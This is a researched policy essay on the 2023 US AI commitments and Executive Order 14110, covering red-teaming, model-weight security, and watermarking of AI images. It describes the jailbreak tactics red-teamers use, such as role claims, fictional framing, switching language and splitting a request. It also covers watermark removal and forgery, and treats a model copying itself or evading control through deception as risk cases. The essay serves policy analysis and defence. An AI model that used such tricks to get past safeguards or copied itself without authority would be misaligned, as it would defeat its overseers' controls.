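# "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy": The Three-Part Formula in 2023 US AI Policy and What Became of Its Parts

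## The two 2023 documents and the words they inherited

In 2023, the administration of US President Joe Biden presented its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) under the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Two documents use the phrase. One is a list of eight voluntary promises, under the headings safety, security and trust, that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023 (the 2023 commitments). The other is Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which has the phrase in its title. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

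Since then, officials have kept some parts of the policy, renamed some and dropped others. This may be partly because the formula listed safety and security separately, which let a new administration drop the first and keep the second. Judging this explanation requires knowing what the two documents were, whom they bound, and what the words meant before the White House joined them.

### The company commitments

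On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and three younger developers of large AI models, Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, opens with a short statement of principle, followed by eight promises, from testing models before release to marking AI-generated images. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight more companies that signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple, the sixteenth and last company, signed on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

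None of the companies took on a legal duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the July announcement. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) makes the same point, but also rates the commitments as the administration's most serious step so far towards regulating AI. The White House also set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, regard that as a key design flaw, because the companies made their promises in public but nobody was responsible for monitoring their progress or reporting it to the public.

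The administration meant the arrangement as a stopgap. In September the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that an executive order was on the way. WilmerHale reported that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, wanted Congress to give the government authority to make the companies' steps permanent. The signatories stated that they intended the promises to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the commitments have no fixed end date. The revocation of the 2023 order did not meet that condition, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments at that point.

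The promises were also narrower than the announcement suggested. Where a promise mentioned particular models, the July text limited it to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier meant the most capable models then on the market, and the White House's examples were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The model-specific promises therefore covered no product that the public could use at the time. Three days after the announcement, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not cover systems as capable as GPT-4 or less so, and that they seemed to leave out specialised systems as well (CNAS, 2023).

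That limit applies to five of the eight promises: testing, guarding models against theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made content and public reporting. The other three concern information sharing, research on social harms and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They mention no particular models, so they applied from the day of signing.

In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) limited the same promises to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. The White House gave no reason for the change, but it was probably made because several of the new signatories were not competing to build the most capable general model. Under the July wording, a firm like Salesforce or IBM could have released new models for years without triggering a promise. Under the September wording, a new model counts if it beats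 the company's previous best, even if it trails GPT-4. Neither version specifies whether "current" means current at signing or at each later release. If it means at signing, almost every serious model would eventually be covered. If it means at each release, the threshold rises with every flagship, and a smaller or cheaper model released afterward is not covered. It is also unclear whether the first seven companies adopted the September wording, since the White House did not address this when it announced the second group.

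### The executive order

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to executive branch officials and agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021) for the Congressional Research Service. Such orders generally affect private individuals only indirectly. A president also may not use one to spend more than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

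Executive orders are also easy to undo. A later president can revoke one with a new order, without anyone's consent, unless Congress has written the old order's terms into a statute. Both publications give the same example. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009.

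The 2023 order was mostly an order of this ordinary kind, on an unusual scale. According to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), it directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions. Much of it consists of assignments with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance, had 270 days to produce guidelines for AI developers. In July 2024 the White House reported that agencies had finished all their 270-day tasks on schedule. The order did not bind the independent regulatory agencies, which its definition of "agency" leaves out. Biden could only encourage them to take part.

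Biden needed powers granted by Congress to place duties on companies, and the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) relies on two statutes for them. The first, the Defense Production Act, lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce was to require developers of the most powerful models, and owners of very large computing clusters, to report to the government. The second, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gives presidents economic powers in a declared national emergency, in this case one that an earlier order had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Under this act, the Secretary was to propose rules for US cloud-computing firms whose foreign customers train large models. Because both statutes concern defence or emergencies, even a measure aimed at safe products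 needed a legal basis in national security.

The commitments had no legal force, so a successor had nothing to revoke. The order legally bound agencies and some companies, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

### The terms of art, and three words without a definition

Both documents use a small technical vocabulary. The order defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by a dedicated team that behaves like an adversary. Such a team might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. WilmerHale's lawyers described the practice to their clients as simulating attacks or misuse, which is its meaning in computer security. The White House defined it more broadly, and its examples of what a red team might find include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. An AI system can give a biased answer without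 being attacked, so the order was already using a security method partly for safety.

Model weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Training sets them at great expense, and anyone who copies them has the model, so a promise to protect weights resembles a promise to protect a trade secret.

A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and can serve many purposes. GPT-4, for example, can write code, translate or draft a letter. The September text of the commitments refers to "generative AI (foundation) model technology" where the July text had only "AI technology". The order introduced a narrower category, the dual-use foundation model. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform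 well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards don't change the classification, so a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dual-use even if its developer has trained it to refuse.

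The order's list of definitions has 33 entries, but none for "safety", "security" or "trustworthy". The July commitments explain their three headings, but the first two explanations are nearly circular. Safety means that companies must make sure their products are safe, and security means that they must build systems that "put security first". Each explanation also lists things for companies to do. Readers have to supply their own working definitions.

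Safety, in the sense that fits most of the material, is protection from harm that an AI system causes through its faults, its behaviour or its ordinary use. A health chatbot that gives a parent the adult dose of a medicine for a small child has a safety problem, even though nobody has attacked it. Security is protection against a deliberate adversary, who may attack the system or use it to harm other people. A shop's support bot has a security failure if a fraudster talks it into revealing another customer's address. National security is wider than computer security and means protecting the state and its infrastructure from serious threats, such as a foreign intelligence service that uses a model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and leaves a region without electricity.

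These senses overlap at the point the drafters worried about most. If a person with no training asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and gets a good answer, it is a security problem because the person is an adversary, a safety problem because the product behaved dangerously, and a threat to the state because an epidemic could follow. An official's choice of label depends on whether he looks at the person, the model or the possible outcome.

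### The words before July 2023

None of the three words was new to US policy. In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It covered only AI that federal agencies design, buy or use, and it exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Its title includes "trustworthy", and its stated aim is to foster public trust and confidence. The fourth of the nine principles serving that aim is "Safe, secure, and resilient".

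In 2020, safety and security together formed one of nine principles of trustworthy AI. The text explaining that principle leans towards security, focusing on resilience against weaknesses, manipulation and malicious exploitation. Other principles cover much of what a layman would call safety. One requires AI to be accurate, reliable and effective, and another requires regular testing and some means of switching off a system that performs in ways its users did not intend.

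Two more documents came between that order and the commitments. In its 2023 fact sheets, the White House described its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a measure to safeguard "Americans' rights and safety", which pairs safety with rights and omits security. In January 2023, NIST issued its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The companies' July promises cite the framework as an example of a shared standard for safety. Biden's order cites it for different purposes. Among other things, the order lists it beside the Blueprint as a step towards equity and civil rights, makes it the base for new guidelines on generative AI, and pairs it with "other appropriate security guidance" for operators of critical infrastructure. Officials evidently did not associate the framework with only one of the three words.

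The wording took some months to settle. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House described the aim as "responsible, trustworthy, and ethical innovation". Biden told the executives that they had a responsibility to validate their products for safety and security before release, so those two terms were already paired. All three nouns appeared together on 21 July, as the principles of safety, security and trust, but the adjectives still varied. That day's fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the goal as "safe, secure, and transparent" development. The list of promises does too, but its title uses "trustworthy". By September the White House was describing the July promises as a step towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI",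 although the text that the companies signed still had "transparent". The October order then used the phrase in its title, which settled the wording.

The 2020 order and the 2023 phrase share most of their vocabulary but arrange it differently. The 2020 order treated safety and security as parts of trustworthiness, while the 2023 formula lists all three side by side, as if trustworthiness were an addition to the other two. The 2020 order spread safety in the everyday sense over several lines, so deleting "safe" from its fourth principle would have left the duties of accuracy, testing and shutdown in place. In the 2023 formula, the single word "safe" stands for all of that and is easy to delete.

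The comparison is not quite fair. Trump's 2020 order gave agencies rules for their own software, while the commitments addressed companies selling products to the public, so one would expect their lists to differ. A phrase in a title is also not the same as the measures beneath it. The July drafters did not explain why they chose three parallel headings over one, and they may have chosen three only because they were convenient in a speech.

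## What the commitments put under safety and what under security

The companies made eight commitments. The two listed under safety were to test their models and to share what they learned about the risks. The two listed under security were to protect their model weights and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses.

### The two safety promises

The testing promise commits companies to red-team their models, using their own staff and independent experts. The White House asked them to pay particular attention to five areas:

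- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a model makes it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software
- what a model can do once someone connects it to tools, including control over physical equipment
- whether a model can make copies of itself
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination

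The cyber entry notes that the ability to find software flaws also helps people who defend software, so a company might reasonably leave it in the product. The commitments make no such allowance for weapons. They also omit nuclear weapons without explanation, although the 2023 order included them three months later in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

Companies promised to run the tests, describe their procedures in public reports and support research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and resistance to misuse. They did not promise to hold back a model that does badly. A company that found its new model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent would have kept this promise by testing and reporting, even if it then released the model. The White House didn't specify any test result that should stop a release. The promise covers only "major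 public releases", not models that a company uses only in-house.

When eight more companies signed in September, the White House softened the testing promise slightly. Companies now had to cover the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming had to be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contracts. The information-sharing promise gained the same clause about laws and contracts. The wording of the two security promises did not change. The White House probably made these changes for practical reasons, not because it cared less about safety. A firm that sells customer-service software has little reason to test it for radiological weapons risks, and testing and information sharing are the activities most likely to give outsiders access to customers' data.

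Under the information-sharing promise, companies would set up or join a forum to develop common standards and exchange information about "trust and safety risks", dangerous or unexpected abilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. If users discover a phrase that makes one company's chatbot ignore its training to refuse, the phrase may also work on a competitor's chatbot, and a forum would let the competitor fix the problem before anyone tries it there. The promise is loosely worded, since the forum "can" help members share information but no company committed to passing on any particular item by any date. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of this kind. Its executive director testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), so at least one audience in Congress treats the forum's subject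 as security.

The White House sorted the commitments inconsistently even on the first day. Its introduction to the July text lists sharing best practices and standards under security, although the promise to share them is under safety. Biden did the same in his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and he also put "the risks to our national security" under security. The White House fact sheet called red-teaming "security testing" while listing it under a heading about safe products. Others picked up the label, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, whose *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the first promise as "AI security testing".

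### How testers look for weapons knowledge

Red-teaming a model for weapons risks differs from checking it for mistakes, because the testers want to know what a malicious person could get from it, including by tricking it.

The July text refers to lowering "barriers to entry", so testers imitate someone who wants a weapon but can't yet make one, such as a biology student with bad intentions and little laboratory experience. Specialists then list the points where that person would normally get stuck. Those points are worth testing because a model that only repeats introductory textbook material gives little help.

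Next the testers question two versions of the model. One was never trained to refuse requests, or the company has removed that training, so its answers show what the model can do. The other is the version customers will get, and its answers show whether the safeguards work. Testers who tried only the customer version might mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

Testers of the customer version act like determined users. They claim to be teachers, present the request as part of a novel, ask in another language, or split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones.

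The specialists then grade the answers on whether they are correct and whether the same person could have found them as easily with a search engine. Researchers call the difference between what someone can do with and without the model "uplift". The most direct way to measure it is to give one group of novices the model and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often have to rely on expert judgement instead.

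Finally, the company decides how to respond, for example by training the model further, adding a filter that blocks certain topics, limiting who gets access, or holding the model back. The testers should then try again, because a fix for one trick may not stop another.

Outside specialists are important here because these risks existed before the models. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by the think tank's researchers, Michael Depp described the risks as existing problems to which AI is being added. Testers therefore need wide expertise and can draw on earlier work. His colleague Caleb Withers cited researchers who had "inverted" an AI drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. He also cited others who had shown that a system based on GPT-4 could plan and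 carry out complex experiments, some of which involved making chemical weapons.

Withers added that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. A red team can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it has none, because another tester might find one by asking a better question. The commitments also probably didn't cover the medicine tool, because it was a specialised system.

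According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the seven companies already did internal red-teaming in 2023, and the new element was that all of them agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) found no clear outline of how anyone would choose the outside testers. Its one example was the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August, where Google, OpenAI and others were to have their systems tested. A crowd of volunteers is well suited to finding biased answers and simple tricks that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but testing on weapons questions requires vetted specialists and confidential results.

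Since then, many developers have written policies that partly fill the largest gap in the promise, which was that a bad result had no consequence. METR, which evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has to add new protections. A threshold is useful only if outsiders can tell when a company has crossed it and what the company will then do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found such policies too vague to predict companies' decisions or to check whether they had kept their word. Outside testing also remains uneven, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its varied work with external testers.

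### The two security promises

The commitment on model weights covers only those that are "proprietary and unreleased". Companies agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property and to give access only to people whose jobs require it. They also agreed to run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff or contractors who misuse their legitimate access, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

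Each company promised an insider-threat programme that matches the protection it already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so companies with laxer protection promised less.

Of the four promises, this one probably added the least to what companies were already doing. Tim Fist of CNAS noted that they had an obvious financial reason to protect weights, since training a leading system cost tens of millions of dollars. A few months later, OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it was "continuing to invest" in these safeguards and shared the weights of such models only with Microsoft, its technology partner.

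The bounty promise is based on an established practice in computer security. Software companies pay people who find a flaw and report it privately, so that they can fix it before criminals use it. The AI companies agreed to set up similar rewards, contests or prizes for their models, or to add the models to their existing schemes. The White House gave "unsafe behaviors" as its only example of a weakness that might earn a reward.

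How well this works depends on who runs the model. When the company runs it and customers reach it over the internet, one fix protects everybody. Depp pointed out that this fails for a model such as Meta's Llama 2, which people download and run themselves. Each user has to repair their own copy, and attackers can learn of a flaw from a careless public report while most copies still have it.

### How companies protect weights, and against whom

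*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. Some of the methods are routine, such as guessing a password or attacking out-of-date software. Others include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, and breaking in with guns. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though often against other kinds of target. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

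Stolen weights are valuable because the thief doesn't have to pay for training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also use the model without a company monitoring the questions or refusing to answer them.

Access limits, one of the three kinds of protection in the promise, are practical because most people who work with a model never need to copy it. An engineer can send it questions through a narrow software interface that returns only the answers. Some of RAND's interviewees thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access was cut to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

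To detect insider threats, the company logs each use of the weights, and software or staff look for odd patterns, such as an employee who starts copying large files shortly before leaving. The company can also require a second person's approval for sensitive actions.

A secure environment means, at a minimum, that the weights are kept on guarded servers and never on anyone's laptop. Stricter versions isolate the storage and use hardware to limit how much data can leave. Such limits are possible because a chatbot's answer is tiny, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If the hardware let out one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, and somebody might notice in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work without hindering legitimate use.

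RAND grouped the measures into five security levels, according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, bug bounties |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, narrow software interfaces to the weights |
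| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The 2023 promise is hard to place on this scale. Insider-threat programmes first appear at level 3, so a company that took that part of the promise seriously would be aiming fairly high, but one that protected weights only as well as its other trade secrets might stop well short of level 3. Bill Drexel of CNAS, worried about Chinese efforts to steal models, warned companies in July 2023 to expect elaborate attempts of a kind that had succeeded in high-security environments before. Defending against such attempts calls for level 4 or 5, and in 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable.

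*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, estimates that the leading companies had probably reached about level 3 by 2026. That fits Anthropic's description of its own security standard, quoted in the critical newsletter post *AI companies aren't planning to secure*. Anthropic claims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but excludes from that claim state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing. The post also reports that Google DeepMind planned roughly level 3 for systems close to doing AI research without people and level 4 for systems that do it, but called these plans recommendations. This evidence is weak, since it consists of an outsider's estimate and companies' descriptions of themselves, but all of it points to a gap in protection against states.

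Companies may be unable to close that gap alone. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale from model weights to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They think most leading developers might already follow the practices at the lower levels, but that some measures at the highest levels may need government help.

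Their study also shows that the 2023 promise was narrow, because the companies agreed to protect only the weights and not the algorithms. Improvements in algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival could gain years by stealing them. Unlike weights, these improvements can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

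Someone can also misuse a closely guarded model without copying its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The report does not mention stolen weights. A good insider-threat programme ought to catch this kind of access, but the 2023 commitments include one only to protect weights.

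### Five cases on the boundary

Security usually differs from safety in that it involves a deliberate adversary. The White House didn't adopt this distinction, but comparing it with the headings in the July text shows where the drafters divided the two differently.

A user might trick a chatbot into giving instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The White House put this under safety, where it said companies should test for biological risks and share information about ways around a model's refusals. By the intent test, it would be a security matter instead. RAND researchers similarly counted guarding against the misuse of a legitimate service as part of AI security.

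The intent test is hard to apply, though, because a company sees a user's question but not the motive. A curious student and a terrorist might type the same words and get the same answer, and the company would have to fix the same fault in either case.

Stealing a model's weights is deliberate, so it falls under security by both the intent test and the July text. If an employee uploads the weights to a public website by mistake, it counts as a safety failure under the intent test because nobody meant any harm. The July text still puts it under security, where companies promised to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". Neither of the security promises stops a company from publishing its weights on purpose. In all three cases, strangers could end up running the model with its safeguards removed.

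A model that copies itself to another computer is harder to classify. The drafters listed this under safety, and it also counts as safety under the intent test if nobody told the model to do it, because no person attacked anything. Someone might reply that the model itself is the adversary, since an AI system with access to a company's servers is in some ways like an employee with a key. A copy on an outside machine also means that the weights have left the company's systems, which the weights promise is meant to prevent. If a criminal instructed the model to spread, the adversary is human and the case is plainly one of security. The right heading therefore depends on what started the copying, and investigators may not know that until long afterwards.

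The mismatch is reversed for bounties. A nurse might notice that a health chatbot recommends twice the correct dose whenever a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, report it and collect a reward. The White House put such rewards under security, but by the intent test this is a safety problem, because nobody attacked the chatbot and the nurse was trying to help.

The drafters may have put bounties under security because bounties mostly catch problems that remain after release, while the White House described safety as making sure that products are safe before the public gets them. The origin of bounties in computer security may be a weaker explanation, since red-teaming has the same background and the drafters put it under safety. These are guesses, because the drafters didn't explain their choice.

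The last case is a biased answer. Suppose a model that sorts job applications ranks the same CV lower when the applicant's name sounds foreign. If no adversary caused the bias, this is a safety problem, and the testing promise includes bias and discrimination. In 2023 the White House also put bias under trust, in the promises on public reporting and research. An adversary can cause bias too, for example by slipping slanted examples into the training data. RAND treats such "poisoning" as relevant to the security of AI systems, but left it out of a study about theft.

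The headings and the intent test agree on stolen weights and, more or less, on bias. They disagree on the pathogen and the bounty. For the self-copying model, whether they agree depends on facts that aren't in the July text.

The commitments put the most serious threats to the state under safety. The phrase "national security" occurs twice in the eight promises, both times in the testing promise. One passage refers to "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", which treats biological and cyber risks as matters of both safety and national security. The two promises under security do not mention national security and instead concern intellectual property, trade secrets, bounties and unsafe behaviour.

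The companies' later policies also combine safety and security. The twelve that METR compared are all of a type usually called safety policies, and protecting model weights is one of their common elements. Four have "safety" in their titles and one, Cohere's, has "secure". RAND described such policies as setting "safety requirements (not limited to security)", which treats security as part of safety. The 2023 order also covered both in a single duty to report on tests and on weights.

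Because of this overlap, an official who cared only about national security could drop the word "safety" and still have good reason to test models for weapons and cyber capabilities. When officials relabelled testing as security work in 2025, they were using a description the Biden White House had already used. Testing for bias had no national security justification. The case for tool use and self-replication is less clear, because a model that can operate physical equipment or spread across computers might count as a national security threat, but the July text doesn't describe either capability that way.

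### The reactions of CNAS and EPIC

CNAS and EPIC both published responses on 24 July 2023. The CNAS researchers were fairly positive. Paul Scharre, the think tank's executive vice president, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Fist thought the small number of signatories was less of a problem than it looked, because the seven included most of the companies with the expertise and computing power to build the most advanced systems.

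Their strongest objection concerned companies that publish their weights. The White House fact sheet said that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which Scharre called a "gaping hole". Once weights are public, anyone can modify the model to remove its safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 the week of the announcement, and according to Scharre, someone put an uncensored version of one variant online within a day. Fist explained that users can do this by fine-tuning, or training the published model a little further. He argued that if companies may freely publish their most advanced models, many of the other safety and security promises become much less valuable.

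This objection is persuasive for models with dangerous abilities. A red team may spend months confirming that a model refuses to help with weapons, but an outsider with the weights can undo the refusals. The objection is weaker for models that can't do much harm, where publishing the weights lets more people study and improve them. The July text doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of model. The White House may have found it difficult to go further because Meta was one of the seven companies it wanted to sign. The September version repeated the weights promise unchanged.

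EPIC was more critical. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, welcomed the administration's use of its powers but said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She wanted Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules that make AI fair and transparent and protect privacy and civil rights. EPIC also noted that the White House had given no method for holding the companies to account. Fitzgerald's priorities mostly match the promises listed under trust, and she didn't mention weapons or stolen weights. Both organisations thought binding rules should follow, but they worried about different harms.

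Officials had largely conceded the point about binding rules before either response appeared. In the NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, Jeff Zients said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments and also needed legislation. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he said legislation would have to help the government get the experts it needed. In a report that KTVZ carried, his deputy Bruce Reed argued that the commitments would help industry and government develop the capacity to make AI safe and secure. Officials also admitted that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, but argued that the full list would raise standards.

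None of them explained how the government would enforce a voluntary promise in the meantime. The lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could use Section 5 of its founding statute, which lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has previously treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as a possible violation. The commission would probably find it easier to show that a company had no bounty scheme than to prove that its storage was not "appropriately secure" or that it had paid too little attention to biological risks. Fist suggested, more practically, pairing the commitments with ways for companies to prove that they had met them. He thought this mattered especially for security, where a measure can exist on paper without being good enough to reduce the risk.

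## What the commitments put under trust

Four of the eight commitments are under trust, which the White House's fact sheets expanded to "Earning the Public's Trust". Companies promised to help people recognise AI-made images and sound, to publish reports on their models, to prioritise research on social harms such as bias, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

### The four promises

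The marking promise covers audio and visual content but not text. Companies could use watermarking, which hides a mark in the content, or provenance, which attaches a record of where the content came from, or both. The mark has to identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies also promised tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their own systems, but did not specify who could use them.

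The promise has several gaps. It exempts content that is easily distinguished from reality, such as a cartoon dragon, and content designed to be recognisably artificial, such as an AI assistant's default voice. It applies only to systems launched after the company has developed its marking method, and the White House set no deadline for developing one. The companies also agreed to less than the fact sheet describes. According to the fact sheet, they would work to "ensure that users know" when content is AI-generated, but they agreed only to "enable users to understand" this. A hidden mark readable only with special software might satisfy the companies' wording but not the fact sheet's.

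Under the reporting promise, companies publish a report on each significant new public model within scope. The report covers safety evaluations, performance limits that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies can withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The White House did not ask for outside review of the reports, and it let companies decide which releases were significant.

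The research promise is vaguer. Companies agreed to prioritise research on societal risks and "generally" to support their trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and the protection of children. The White House had set a higher standard in its introduction to the July text, where trust meant "ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination". A company could keep the research promise by funding a study of biased hiring software without acting on the result. The White House also toned down its description of the problem. In July it wrote that AI's record showed the "insidiousness and prevalence" of these dangers, but its September fact sheet referred to their "potential magnitude and prevalence".

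Finally, companies agreed to support the development of advanced AI for challenges such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They also promised to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. EPIC summarised this as "greater deployment of advanced AI systems". The summary is blunt but fair, because this is the one promise that mainly encourages companies to do more of what they already wanted.

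### One image, from creation to re-upload

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street, planning to pass it off as news. The company that runs the generator uses both a watermark and a provenance record.

First, a program called an encoder adds the watermark by making changes to the image's pixels that are too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching decoder can find later. Google's SynthID works this way. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the encoder runs on the finished picture, so Google can use it with any image generator. A watermark can carry only a little information, often just a reference number that points to a fuller record.

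The company then attaches that fuller record. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. The record, called a manifest, can list the tool, the date and whether AI made the picture. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches the file. The company signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the right software can recalculate the hash and check that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

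*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Microsoft staff, examines both methods. It stresses that a valid record identifies the signer and rules out later changes, but doesn't prove that the content is true.

Next, the user crops the picture and brightens it. If the editing program supports the standard, it can add the changes to the history and sign the result. If it doesn't, the hash no longer matches, and a checker can tell that somebody changed the file but not how. The watermark will probably survive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports robustness above 99% for SynthID's image watermark under common edits. AI editing is a more serious threat because the model redraws the picture, which may erase the hidden pattern. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends treating this kind of editing as a stress test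 for any watermark.

The user then takes a screenshot, which creates a new file with no manifest. The decoder can often still find the watermark, read the reference number and retrieve the company's stored copy of the record. However, the stored hash won't match the screenshot, so the checker can't confirm that the screenshot shows exactly the picture the company signed. Someone could have added a body to the floodwater, for example. Young and colleagues would show such uncertain results to forensic investigators but not to the general public, who might trust them too much.

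When the user uploads the picture, the social media platform may remove whatever record is left, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes as routine. If the platform deletes the record but doesn't change the picture, the watermark can still lead to the stored copy, and the hash will match. If the platform also compresses the picture, the hash won't match.

A viewer may therefore see a fake flood with no label. She can infer very little from this, since most genuine photographs don't have a label either. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record would be suspicious only if people attached records to all content, real and synthetic.

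Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from three checks: the manifest, the watermark and a "fingerprint", which matches a file against a database of known content. Only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash or the watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash, so a watermark alone was never enough.

### When someone attacks the marks

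Cropping and compression happen in ordinary use. Someone who wants to deceive people has better options, such as using a model whose developer adds no marks or removing the marks that another developer adds. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal contest used a generative model to rebuild images without the marks while keeping the quality high.

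An attacker can also forge a watermark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) distinguishes a watermark's robustness, which is whether it survives changes to the image, from its security, which is whether it resists forgery. A robust watermark can still be insecure if attackers can copy it from one image to another.

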